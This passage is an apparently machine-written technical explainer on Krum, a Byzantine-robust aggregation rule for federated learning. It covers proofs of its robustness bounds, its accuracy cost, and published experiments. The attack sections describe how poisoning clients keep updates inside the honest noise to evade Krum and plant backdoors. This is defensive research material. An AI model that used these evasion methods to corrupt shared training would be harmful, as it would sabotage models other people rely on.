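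Ruling out anything worse requires a proof. Allouah and colleagues showed that Krum's coefficient is at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), and Bareilles and colleagues lowered this bound to (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f). For 100 clients with f = 10, the two bounds are 6.75 and 6.56. Both apply to the later version of Krum, which includes one more neighbour in each score. That version also returns 0.5 in the example above, where the upper bound on its coefficient is 9.7.

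In the newer proof, s(x) is the average squared distance from an update x to the n − f nearest updates, counting x itself at distance zero. This is the Krum score divided by n − f.

1. **The winner's score is at most 2Σ_S.** It cannot exceed the average score of the updates in S. Each of those scores is in turn at most the average squared distance to the members of S, because S also has n − f members and the score uses the nearest n − f updates. Averaged over all pairs in S, the squared distance equals exactly 2Σ_S.
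2. **The winner's neighbours overlap with S.** Two groups of n − f updates out of n must have at least n − 2f in common. For each update xⱼ in the overlap, the path from the winner x to the mean x̄_S can go through xⱼ. For any t > 0, the inequality ‖a + b‖² ≤ (1 + t)‖a‖² + (1 + 1/t)‖b‖² splits the squared distance into two parts, one from x to xⱼ and one from xⱼ to x̄_S. Averaging over the overlap gives

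   ‖x − x̄_S‖² ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · [ (1 + t) · s(x) + (1 + 1/t) · Σ_S ]

The fraction appears because the overlap may contain only n − 2f updates, while s(x) and Σ_S are averages over n − f. Replacing s(x) by 2Σ_S turns the bracket into (3 + 2t + 1/t) · Σ_S. The constant comes from choosing t = 1/√2, which minimizes the factor at 3 + 2√2 = (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83.

Choosing t = 1 gives a factor of 6, which Allouah and colleagues had obtained by the same method. The improvement over that factor is about 3 per cent.

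The new measure also improves on the old theorem in the setting for which Blanchard and colleagues wrote it. When the honest updates do come from one distribution, the honest mean has expected value g, and the expected variance of the honest updates is at most dσ². The average output of a rule with coefficient κ therefore lies within √κ · √d · σ of g. In the direction condition, √κ can take the place of η:

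| Clients (n) | Byzantine (f) | η in the 2017 theorem | Upper bound on κ | √κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 6 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 20.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 30 | 59.3 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 45 | 167 | 32.1 | 5.7 |

With 20 clients, a gradient 3.2 times the noise is enough, whereas the 2017 theorem required 14.4 times. The bound on κ depends only on the share of Byzantine clients, so it does not get worse as the federation grows. This largely answers the question about η, at least for the later version of Krum. Both measures still get worse quickly as the Byzantine share approaches one half. The problem late in training also remains, because a gradient that tends to zero eventually falls below 3.2 times the noise.

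### What a bounded κ promises about accuracy

A finite κ leads to a guarantee for training as a whole. Allouah and colleagues consider gradient descent in which each client computes its gradient on all its local data, so there is no sampling noise. They write G² for the largest variance that the honest clients' gradients can have at any point (this G is a number, unlike the distribution G above). After T rounds with a suitable step size, the server can pick out a model at which the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at most

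4κG² + C/T

where C depends on the smoothness of the cost and on the starting point. If all honest clients have identical data, G is zero and any finite κ is good enough for training to reach a flat point eventually. If their data differ, the term 4κG² never goes away. At κ = 6.56, the guarantee allows the average gradient to remain as long as 5.1 times G, however many rounds the server runs.

No algorithm can guarantee an error below order (f/n) · G² when honest clients have different data and Byzantine clients can hide among them. No aggregation rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 for 100 clients with f = 10. Krum's bound is more than fifty times that. For the same case, Allouah and colleagues prove a bound of 0.84 for the trimmed mean, which drops the f highest and f lowest values of each weight and averages the rest. They call Krum's coefficient suboptimal because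 it stays roughly constant when f/n is small, while the trimmed mean's falls towards zero.

Sampling noise brings out another cost. For clients that use random batches and send a running average of their recent gradients, known as momentum, the corresponding theorem contains a noise term proportional to

σ · √( (1728κ + 288/(n − f)) / T )

Only the part with n − f shrinks as honest clients join, because their errors partly cancel in an average. For 100 clients with f = 10, the κ part is about 11,300 and the n − f part is about 3.2, so Krum's guarantee gains almost nothing from having 90 honest clients. The constants in such proofs are loose and do not predict how slowly a real model would train. The whole term still falls to zero as T grows, so the noise delays convergence but does not prevent it.

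These results concern the gradient on the honest clients' training data, which is only indirectly related to main-task accuracy. Two models may have equally small gradients but very different test accuracy. A backdoored model can also satisfy the inequality, because an attacker may plant the backdoor with updates that stay within the ordinary spread of the honest ones. The bounds also assume that at most f clients are Byzantine, where f is set by the server, although *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* extends the argument to cases where the assumed f differs from the true one.

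When every client is honest and the server sets f to zero, Krum can estimate the honest mean less accurately than averaging does. Averaging has a coefficient of exactly zero, because its output is the honest mean. Krum's upper bound is still 5.83, and according to a lower bound by Bareilles and colleagues, its true coefficient with 100 clients is at least 0.96. In the worst case, then, Krum's output is about as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update is.

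## Does Krum hold up when clients do attack?

Krum withstands crude attacks, in which Byzantine clients send updates far from everyone else's. It often fails against attackers who keep their updates within the spread of the honest ones. The proofs allow this because they limit how far attackers can move the result, but not how much harm a move of that size does.

### The first experiments

Krum's designers, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020), first tested it on a spam filter. Their patent application, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, filed in November 2017, describes the tests. Twenty clients trained a small neural network with two hidden layers on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. Each honest client computed its gradient from three emails per round. A third of the clients were Byzantine and sent random vectors, drawing each entry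 from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 200. Averaging did not converge, while Krum performed as if there had been no attack.

Random vectors of this size are easy to exclude. In a model with 10,000 weights, each vector is typically about 200 × √10,000 = 20,000 long, and two of them lie about 28,000 apart. The Byzantine updates are far from the honest ones and from each other, so none can get a low score. The medoid, the update with the smallest sum of distances to all the others, was about as robust as Krum in this test even though it has no guarantee of resilience. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for Krum's particular way of counting neighbours.

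In a harder test, 45 per cent of the clients were Byzantine. Each of them computed a very accurate gradient from the whole dataset, reversed its direction, and scaled it to a large length before sending it. The test was run on Spambase and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After 500 rounds, Krum was as accurate as averaging was without attackers, provided that each honest client used about 20 examples per batch.

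In the published NIPS reviews, one reviewer objected that 500 rounds show only an early phase of training. Even with batches of 100, a client processes 50,000 images in that time, fewer than the 60,000 in MNIST. So the experiments covered the period when the gradient tends to be largest and Krum's guarantee is strongest.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) ran a similar test in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* with 20 clients, 6 of them Byzantine. The model was again a network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST for 500 rounds with batches of 32. The attackers sent the negative sum of all honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. Krum learned more slowly than averaging did without an attack, but reached the same accuracy.

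Krum also did better than the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates), which both converged to bad solutions. The coordinate-wise median never returns an absurd value here, but the attackers still shift it. If six of 20 values lie far below the rest, the median falls between the fourth and fifth lowest of the 14 honest values, and the same bias recurs in every weight. Krum leaves the six remote updates out of the honest clients' scores, so they don't shift its result in this way.

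### Deviations that fit inside the honest noise

Krum's score reduces the difference between two updates to a single number, their squared distance. A squared distance of 1 can mean that the updates differ a little in every weight or by 1 in a single weight. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed how much an attacker can exploit this when the model has many weights.

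Suppose that the honest updates have noise with standard deviation σ in each of d weights. Two honest updates then have an expected squared distance of 2dσ². The honest mean lies closer to them, at a squared distance of about dσ² from each. An update that equals the honest mean, except for a deviation γ in one weight, is at a squared distance of about

dσ² + γ²

from each honest update. It looks no more remote than an honest update until γ reaches σ√d. In the network that El Mhamdi and colleagues trained on MNIST, with about 80,000 weights, √d is 283. A single weight could therefore be off by 283 times its usual noise without making the update look unusual. With a million weights, the factor is 1,000.

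Colluding clients get even more room under Krum, because identical updates lower one another's scores. Take the largest number of attackers that Krum tolerates, so that n = 2f + 3 and each score counts f + 1 neighbours. If all f Byzantine clients send the same vector, each has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero and only two honest ones. The two kinds of score are then roughly as follows:

- A Byzantine update scores 2(dσ² + γ²).
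- An honest update scores (f + 1) · 2dσ².

Krum selects the Byzantine update as long as γ is below about σ√(fd). For 57 clients with f = 27, this raises the factor multiplying σ from 283 to about 1,470.

The theorems on Krum's resilience allow this because they limit only the total distance from the honest mean, and all of that distance may be in one weight. The convergence theorem guarantees only that training reaches a region where the cost function is nearly flat. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a neural network's cost function has many such regions, and that attackers can steer training into one where the model is useless.

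Their experiments support the argument. On MNIST, 30 honest and 27 Byzantine clients trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, using batches of 83 images. The attack lasted only the first 50 rounds, yet with Krum the model was still useless at round 1,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 21 honest and 18 Byzantine clients trained a convolutional network with about a million weights. This time the attack never stopped, and Krum's accuracy at round 1,000 was down by 33 per cent. When the researchers raised the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5, the model learned nothing useful.

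Both experiments used as many attackers as Krum permits. With 9 Byzantine clients out of 39, the MNIST model again became useless at an initial learning rate of 1. At 0.2, Krum withstood the attack, but the smaller steps slowed learning. The nine attackers also harmed Krum on CIFAR-10 but did not affect Bulyan, a rule from the same paper that runs Krum repeatedly and then trims each weight separately. El Mhamdi and colleagues also claim that a single Byzantine client can ruin a model under any rule then known to be resilient, but the smallest group they used against Krum had nine members.

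Krum makes such a deviation worse by applying it at full size. If a server averages ten selected updates and only one contains the deviation, a tenth of it reaches the model. Krum selects a single update, so no honest client's update can offset the error in that round.

An update can also do harm without one conspicuous entry. As explained earlier, a vector close to a short gradient may point the opposite way. *Fall of Empires* shows, in theory and in experiments, that attackers can use this to break both Krum and the coordinate-wise median.

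### How much do attackers need to know?

In these attacks, the Byzantine clients see every honest update before sending their own, which few real attackers could do. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that attackers may not need to see those updates. If all clients draw their data from one distribution, an attacker can estimate the honest mean by computing an ordinary gradient from its own data.

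Baruch and colleagues (2019) developed an attack that malicious clients can use without knowing the other participants' data. It relies on variation among the honest clients' gradients, and they found enough variation even on MNIST, a simple dataset.

Fang and colleagues (2020) compared attackers who saw everything with attackers who knew only what their own clients would have sent. The figures below are main-task accuracies on MNIST under Krum.

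| Model | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86% | 28% | 20% |
| Deep neural network | 89% | 25% | 23% |

Random guessing among ten digits would give 10 per cent accuracy. For the neural network, an attacker with full knowledge lowered accuracy by only two percentage points more than one with partial knowledge. The 2017 theory's assumption of an all-knowing attacker is less extreme than it seems, because an attacker who knows much less can do almost as much damage.

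### Errors scattered across clients

Krum assumes that at most f clients send bad updates and that the other updates contain no errors. Xie and colleagues instead arrange the updates in a table, with one row per client and one column per weight, and allow a limited number of wrong values in each column. The wrong values can be in different rows from one column to the next, so every client's update may contain some.

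A rule that returns one of the received updates, as Krum does, provably cannot be resilient when errors can corrupt different entries in different clients' updates. For example, suppose five clients train a model with five weights, and every entry in their updates should be 1. An error changes the first entry of client 1's update to −100, the second entry of client 2's, and so on. Each weight still has four correct values and one wrong one, but every update contains an error, so Krum cannot select a correct one.

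With f = 1, every update has a Krum score of 40,804, so the tie goes to client 1. Krum returns (−100, 1, 1, 1, 1), whose scalar product with the true gradient is −96, so the step goes in a harmful direction. The coordinate-wise median returns (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) because it can combine sound values from different clients.

Xie and colleagues then tested scattered errors on MNIST with 20 clients. For each of the first 1,000 weights, they flipped several bits in one client's value. Krum and Multi-Krum both got stuck at bad solutions, whatever number f of Byzantine clients the server assumed. A larger f makes Krum ignore more of the distant updates, but that doesn't help when every update is damaged.

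The other test reflects a common arrangement in which several servers each store part of the model. The parameters were spread over 20 servers, and an attacker on one of them altered each incoming value with a probability of 0.05 per cent. A model with 100,000 weights would have 5,000 on that server, so an update would contain 2.5 wrong values on average, and only about 8 per cent of updates would contain none. But for any one weight on that server, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of the 20 clients' values is wrong. Krum failed this test on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The only rules that passed were the coordinate-wise median and a variant that averages the values nearest to the median.

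Strictly speaking, these results fall outside Krum's guarantee, because any client counts as Byzantine if its update contains a wrong value. They matter most where the threat is faulty hardware or a compromised connection. The weakness does not arise when a few clients are malicious and the rest send their updates intact.

### Attacks when clients have very different data

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) give more recent figures for federated learning in *SpectralKrum*. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients so unevenly that some had only a few of the ten classes. In each round, ten clients, two of them Byzantine, trained a small convolutional network with about 10,000 weights. They compared a new rule, SpectralKrum, with eight existing rules under six attacks and in a run without attackers.

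The new rule compares updates in fewer dimensions, which is meant to make honest ones easier to recognize. It uses the server's past steps to estimate the 50 main directions in which the model has been moving, and measures distances between new updates only along those directions. It then selects several updates by their Krum scores, discards those that deviate too much in the remaining directions, and averages the rest.

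The table shows main-task accuracy in per cent, averaged over all training rounds. These averages include the early rounds, when the model has learned little, so they are not final accuracies.

| Attack | Krum | Multi-Krum | Geometric median | SpectralKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 | 44.5 |
| Sign flip: send the opposite of an honest update | 26.4 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| Label flip: train on wrong labels | 27.3 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 39.0 |
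| Min-max: deviate within the honest spread | 26.4 | 50.8 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| Buffer drift: gradually shift the directions SpectralKrum learns | 27.4 | 47.5 | 54.7 | 47.5 |
| Adaptive steer: imitate those directions | 26.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 49.7 |
| Semantic backdoor | 27.8 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 47.2 |

The attacks hardly changed Krum's accuracy, which stayed within about one point of the 26.8 per cent it reached without attackers and was slightly higher under three of the six attacks. But Krum had the lowest accuracy of all nine rules in every row except sign flip and adaptive steer, where a clustering method did worse. Most of its shortfall therefore comes from using Krum on such uneven data rather than from Byzantine clients.

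These figures don't establish that Krum is safe. None of the attacks was tailored to Krum's score, and the two most elaborate ones target rules that learn directions from past updates. A model with such low accuracy also has less accuracy to lose. The eight existing rules did not include plain averaging, so the study can't show how much accuracy Krum would have preserved compared with no defence.

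Multi-Krum did much better, with accuracy of at least 47.5 per cent under every attack. The geometric median was even more accurate in most rows, but it lost 18 points under adaptive steer, which barely affected Multi-Krum. No rule in the table was best against every attack.

SpectralKrum beat the original Krum by 12 to 23 points under attack, but it also averages several updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using fewer dimensions. Multi-Krum is a fairer comparison because it averages several updates too. SpectralKrum beat it only under buffer drift, by 0.05 points, and trailed it by more than 11 points under label flip. Tripathi and colleagues explain that training on wrong labels can produce updates that lie along the same directions as honest ones, so the filter has nothing unusual to detect. SpectralKrum also took about 1,300 milliseconds per round, compared with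 8 for Multi-Krum and 7 for Krum.

The SpectralKrum experiments used one dataset, one small model and at most three Byzantine clients in ten. The attackers followed fixed strategies, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers who tracked the server's estimates in real time might be more effective against SpectralKrum.

### Backdoors

Krum's 27.8 per cent in the backdoor row is accuracy on the main task, so it does not show whether Krum blocked the backdoor. Tripathi and colleagues give no success rates for the backdoor. They report only that most of the rules, including SpectralKrum, reduced its success without eliminating it.

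In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2019), an attacker with a single client made the shared model misclassify chosen inputs with 100 per cent confidence, and the model still converged. Checks on the model's accuracy and on the statistics of the updates could expose the basic attack, so the researchers also developed a stealthier version that accounts for these checks.

Tripathi and colleagues argue that no rule that examines only the updates can fully stop a well-made backdoor, because an attacker can train normally on slightly altered data and produce an update that may look just like one from an honest client with unusual data. They base this on reasoning about the shape of the updates, without measurements.

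In each round, Krum adopts either the attacker's whole backdoor update or none of it. Under averaging, an attacker can make up for its small share of the average by sending a larger update. This is difficult under Krum, because a much larger update would lie far from the others. But Krum offers little protection against a backdoor update of ordinary size that lies near its neighbours.

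## Why does Krum lose accuracy when nobody attacks?

Krum loses most of the statistical benefit of having many clients. When the data are IID, averaging cancels most of the sampling noise in the honest updates. Krum returns a single update with nearly all of its noise, which reduces accuracy even in rounds when nobody attacks.

### What the other clients contribute

Each honest update can be written as Vᵢ = g + eᵢ, where g is the true gradient and eᵢ is noise with mean zero and total variance dσ². The noise vectors are independent, so the variance of their sum is n · dσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

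E‖V̄ − g‖² = n · dσ² / n² = dσ² / n

Here V̄ is the mean of the updates. With 100 clients, averaging removes 99 per cent of the squared noise, so the typical error is a tenth of a single update's. A server that picked one client at random would keep all of the squared noise, dσ².

The same comparison can be made by counting examples, because a client's noise variance is inversely proportional to its batch size. If 100 clients each use a batch of 32, the mean of their updates is as accurate as a gradient computed from 3,200 examples. Krum's output is computed from only 32 examples, because the other 99 updates only help determine which update it selects.

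If the server knew that one particular client was honest, it could train on that client's IID data alone and get gradients about as good as Krum's. In a published review, a NIPS reviewer made the related argument that an engineer should be sure that training on a subset of 10 to 20 million examples would not be enough before accepting Krum's loss of accuracy, since one modest workstation can train on millions.

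Roughly the same reasoning applies to FedAvg, except that each client trains on its whole dataset instead of a single batch. A client that holds 1 per cent of the data sends an update shaped by that 1 per cent, and Krum applies it without averaging it with the others. Krum selects different clients in different rounds, so the model still learns from more of the data over time.

### Does it help that Krum picks a central update?

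Krum chooses an update with close neighbours, which ought to be less noisy than most, and in a model with one weight it often is. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4, and the server assumes f = 2. Under the 2017 rule, each update's score counts its three nearest neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest neighbours | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.42 |
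| 0.6 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.12 |
| 1.4 (two clients) | 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 | 0.20 |

The mean of the honest clients' updates is 1.0, but Krum returns 1.2, so the server's step is 20 per cent too long. Krum's score for the update 1.2 leaves out 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which bring the mean down to 1.0. The rule excludes them because they might come from attackers, although all three come from honest clients.

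Krum still did better than a typical client. Its squared error is 0.04, while the seven updates have a variance of 0.11. This advantage nearly disappears in a model with many weights.

Suppose the noise in each of d weights is independent and normally distributed with variance σ². The squared distance from an update to the true gradient g is then a sum of d squared errors. Its mean is dσ² and its standard deviation is σ²√(2d), which is only √(2/d) times the mean. In a large model, almost every update therefore lies at nearly the same distance from g, because unusually large errors in some weights offset unusually small ones in others.

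The table shows how little it would help if the server knew g and could pick the closest of 100 updates to it. Squared errors are given as percentages of a typical client's squared error.

| Weights (d) | Relative spread, √(2/d) | Closest of 100 updates | Mean of 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | about 68% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | about 96.5% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | about 99.6% | 1% |

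Krum has no access to g, so on average it cannot beat this ideal choice. The same is true of any other rule that returns one of the updates unchanged, however it scores them. The mean does better because it is not limited to the vectors the clients sent.

Real noise is not uniform across directions or clients. If most of it lies along a few directions, the distances between updates vary as they would in a model with fewer weights, and the best update may be noticeably better than the rest. Krum also benefits when some clients use larger batches, because their updates lie closer to everyone else's, so Krum tends to choose them. But an update computed from ten times the usual batch size still has a tenth of the usual noise variance, compared with about a hundredth for the mean of 100 clients' updates.

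### The loss remains at an assumed f of zero

A server that expects no attackers can set f to zero, so that Krum no longer ignores a group of distant updates. In the example with seven clients, Krum then returns 1.0, which happens to equal the mean. Usually no client sends the mean, so Krum can only return the update nearest to it.

A short derivation shows how large the error can be. It uses the later version of Krum, which compares each update with all the others when f is zero. Let v be the variance of the updates, meaning their average squared distance from V̄. The score of an update x is then

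Σⱼ ‖x − Vⱼ‖² = n · ‖x − V̄‖² + n · v

The last term is the same for every candidate, so Krum chooses the update closest to the mean. The smallest of n squared distances cannot exceed their average, which is v. Krum's squared error is therefore at most v, and its robustness coefficient κ is at most 1, well below the general upper bound of 5.83. This derivation does not cover the 2017 version, which ignores the farthest update even when f is zero and so may choose a different update.

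Bareilles and colleagues give a lower bound of (n − 2)/(n + 2), for even n, on Krum's coefficient, which is the worst-case ratio of its squared error to the variance of the clients' updates. In their example with 100 clients, 49 send 1 and 51 send 0. The mean is 0.49 but Krum returns 0, so its squared error is 0.2401. The variance is 0.2499, which gives a ratio of 0.96. When Krum assumes there are no attackers (f = 0), its coefficient therefore lies between 0.96 and 1, compared with zero for averaging.

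Ordinary noise in a large model has almost the same effect as this arrangement of updates. With a million weights and 100 clients, even the update closest to the mean has a squared distance of about 0.996v from it.

An aggregation rule with a poor worst case can still do well in typical cases, as the coordinate-wise median does. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang list a formula that gives the median a worst-case coefficient of 0.96 for 100 clients when none is Byzantine, which is nearly the same as Krum's. With normally distributed noise, however, the median's squared distance from the mean is typically only about 0.006v, because each weight's median draws on the values of all the clients. Under such noise, the median stays far closer to the mean than Krum does.

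### The price of expecting attackers

Most servers that use Krum will assume some attackers, and guarding against them raises any robust rule's worst-case error even when nobody attacks. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that this error grows with the number of Byzantine clients the rule can tolerate. They found almost no earlier theory on how much accuracy robust rules lose without an attack.

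Krum loses accuracy without an attack because a server cannot always tell an honest minority from attackers. Suppose 90 clients send 0 and ten send 1. A rule built to tolerate ten Byzantine clients must return 0, because the ten could be attackers and the other 90 agree. If all 100 clients are honest, the right answer is the mean, 0.1. The squared error is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so κ is at least 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. For n clients and any assumed number f of Byzantine clients, the same argument gives a lower bound of f/(n − f).

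Chen and colleagues extended this analysis to cases where some clients are Byzantine but fewer than the server assumes. For the later version of Krum, their upper bound is 6n/(n − f) when there are none. With 100 clients, the bounds are as follows:

| Assumed f | Lower bound on κ for any such rule | Upper bound on κ for Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.67 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 10 |

The derivation above lowers the 6 in the first row to 1. The general lower bound is not very informative about Krum itself, because Krum returns 0 in the example with 49 ones and 51 zeros at every permitted f, so its coefficient is always at least 0.96. In a large model with IID noise, the assumed f should also make little difference to Krum's typical error, since every update has about the same amount of noise.

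The example with 90 zeros and ten ones also shows how Krum can introduce bias. Suppose a weight matters only for a rare type of email, so a client sends 1 if its batch contains such an email and 0 otherwise. Averaging moves the weight by about 0.1 per round, while Krum returns 0 nearly every time, so the weight hardly moves. This can happen even when the clients' data is perfectly IID and different clients draw the rare emails each round. Sampling noise tends to cancel over many rounds, but this bias keeps the same sign. Larger batches reduce it because more of them contain the rare emails. In a model with many weights, noise in the other weights can mask the effect, though a client is still less likely to be chosen if rare examples make its whole update unusual.

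### What happens when the assumed f is wrong

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the assumed f on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean instead of Krum. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, for 400 rounds with 98 local steps per round. In their most nearly IID setting, each class usually made up 7 to 13 per cent of a client's data. The figures are main-task accuracies in per cent.

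| Assumed f | No Byzantine clients | Four Byzantine clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

Without attackers, raising f, the assumed number of attackers, from 0 to 7 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, though the drop reached 22 points when the clients' data differed strongly. With four attackers, assuming three instead of four lowered accuracy by 50 points, even though the attackers only sent random vectors. Since underestimating the number of attackers did more harm than overestimating it, a cautious server operator has good reason to assume too many and accept the lower accuracy.

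Krum would probably lose more than 2.4 points in the same setting. At an assumed f of 7, the trimmed mean averages the middle two of 16 values for each weight. With normally distributed noise, that average has about a tenth of one client's noise variance, while the update Krum chooses has nearly all of it.

In theory, underestimating the number of Byzantine clients is also a serious problem. Chen and colleagues proved that a rule built for too few of them may have no finite κ, and that training with it can diverge. Their proof uses the trimmed mean, which leaves some extreme values in when there are more of them than it is set to remove.

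Krum fails differently. One example has seven clients and uses the later version of the rule with an assumed f of 1, so each score counts five neighbours. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and three Byzantine clients send −10, −100 and −100.

- An honest update has only three honest neighbours, so its score must include −10 and one of the −100s. The lowest honest score is about 10,278, for 0.8.
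- The update −10 counts the four honest updates and one −100, for a score of about 8,584.

Krum returns −10. The attack that defeated the simple distance rule works again because the honest vectors' scores once more include distances to remote vectors. It needs at least two more attackers than the later version assumes, or three more than the 2017 version. If the server had assumed f = 3, Krum would have returned 1.0.

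Some methods estimate the true number, as rKrum does before computing its scores, according to *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025).

### How noise turns into lost accuracy

Noisier updates do not lower accuracy by a fixed amount. The effect depends on the learning rate (the step size γ), on the batch size and on how long training lasts. A model with one weight x and cost x²/2 shows how. Its minimum is at zero and its gradient is x, so each round gives

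xₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ) · xₜ − γ · e

where e is the noise in the update, with variance s². The first part shrinks the distance to the minimum and the second adds new noise. After many rounds the two balance, and the expected squared distance settles at γs²/(2 − γ). The weight keeps wandering around the minimum without reaching it.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the weight starts at 10 and one client's noise has variance 1. If this weight belongs to a large model, Krum keeps nearly all of that variance, while averaging over 100 clients reduces it to 0.01. The expected squared distances from the minimum are then:

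| Round | Krum | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 50 | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| Long run | 0.053 | 0.0005 |

At round 10, Krum and averaging look equally good because the gradient is still much larger than the noise. By round 50, Krum has nearly stopped improving, while averaging continues to improve. A short experiment can therefore miss the gap.

The server can reduce Krum's error by lowering the learning rate. To match averaging in the long run, it would need a rate of about 0.001, but the distance to the minimum would then take about 660 rounds to halve, compared with seven at the original rate. Alternatively, each client could use a batch 100 times as large. In both cases, training with Krum takes about 100 times as much computation to get the same result. If the learning rate shrinks over time, the noise also cancels eventually, so Krum mainly slows training.

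The loss in main-task accuracy can be much smaller than these ratios suggest. An image classifier picks the class with the highest score, so noise in the weights affects its prediction only if it changes which class scores highest. A model that separates the classes clearly can tolerate a lot of noise, while one that has to make finer distinctions will lose more accuracy.

### Measurements without an attack

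Krum's designers found in their first Spambase test that averaging converged faster than Krum when nobody attacked. Krum's update was based on three emails per round, while averaging used 60.

Blanchard and colleagues also compared several variants without attacks. Krum and the medoid were among the slowest, while Multi-Krum was about as fast as plain averaging. Like Krum, the medoid returns a single update, but it does not leave out distant ones. This suggests that most of the delay comes from returning one update and little from how Krum counts neighbours.

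Another variant fell in between. In round t, it averages all the updates with probability 1/t and otherwise uses Krum, so over 500 rounds it would average only about seven times, mostly near the start. This early averaging is meant to speed up learning when there are no attackers.

Larger batches narrow the gap. In the harder test described earlier, Krum under attack matched attack-free averaging at round 500 once batches reached about 20 examples. Krum's designers reported this under the heading "The Cost of Resilience" and found a similar pattern with a convolutional network.

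This is good evidence that Krum's extra noise can become unimportant early in training on an easy task. At a batch size of 20, averaging over 20 honest clients uses 400 examples per round, and Krum matched it with an update computed from only 20 examples. Blanchard and colleagues call the remedy "slightly increasing the mini-batch size", but going from three examples to 20 means that every client processes nearly seven times as many examples per round.

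The reviewer who objected that round 500 is early in training also said that the accuracies were not yet very good for the task, and asked for results closer to convergence. A gap caused by noise should be easiest to see near convergence, as the example with one weight shows. After 500 rounds at a batch size of 20, the updates that Krum chose had been computed from at most 10,000 images, a sixth of MNIST's training set. The experiment therefore does not show that batches of 20 would be enough for Krum to match averaging in a fully trained model.

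More recent figures tend to come from runs with attackers, which makes it harder to isolate how much accuracy Krum loses because of noise. *LiBRA* (2026), which proposes a new way of selecting clients, reports both accuracy on ordinary examples and the attack's success rate. In one set of runs, FedAvg reached 89.9, 82.0 and 82.8 per cent accuracy in three settings, while Krum reached 87.6, 71.4 and 70.7. Krum's accuracy was about 2 to 12 points lower, but it reduced the attack's success rate from at least 94 per cent to about 10.

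In the first of these settings, Krum's accuracy stayed between 87.5 and 87.7 per cent across four sets of runs, while FedAvg's ranged from 67.9 to 90.0 per cent. The attackers barely affected Krum's accuracy, so most of its shortfall against FedAvg's best results probably comes from the rule itself. Sampling noise may not be the only cause, because differences between clients' data can also widen the gap.

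## What happens when clients hold different kinds of data?

When clients hold different kinds of data, Krum tends to choose updates from clients with one kind and ignore the others. This introduces a bias that stays in the same direction from round to round, so it doesn't cancel over many rounds as sampling noise largely does. Neither more rounds nor larger batches remove it.

An honest update now has three parts:

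Vᵢ = g + (gᵢ − g) + eᵢ

Here g is the average gradient over all honest clients, gᵢ is the gradient on client i's own data, and eᵢ is sampling noise. A larger batch shrinks eᵢ, but a client that uses all its data every round still sends gᵢ, which differs from g if its data are unusual. Averaging cancels the differences gᵢ − g exactly, because g is the mean of the gᵢ. Krum returns a single client's update, so that client's difference remains in full.

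Choosing a single client's update would do little lasting harm if Krum chose all honest clients about equally often. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, argue that a rule which picks single clients must both do this and avoid attackers to converge. But an honest client with unusual data sends updates that are far from the others, so Krum gives it a high score in every round and does not choose it. The model therefore never learns patterns that appear only in that client's data.

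### Two camps of honest clients

Suppose ten honest clients train a model with a single weight. The best value of the weight is 0 for six of them and 1 for the other four. Each client sends the change that would take the weight to its own best value, so if the weight starts at 0, six clients send 0 and four send 1. With an assumed f of 2, the 2017 version of Krum counts six neighbours for each update.

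| Update | Six nearest neighbours | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (six clients) | five 0s, one 1 | 1 |
| 1 (four clients) | three 1s, three 0s | 3 |

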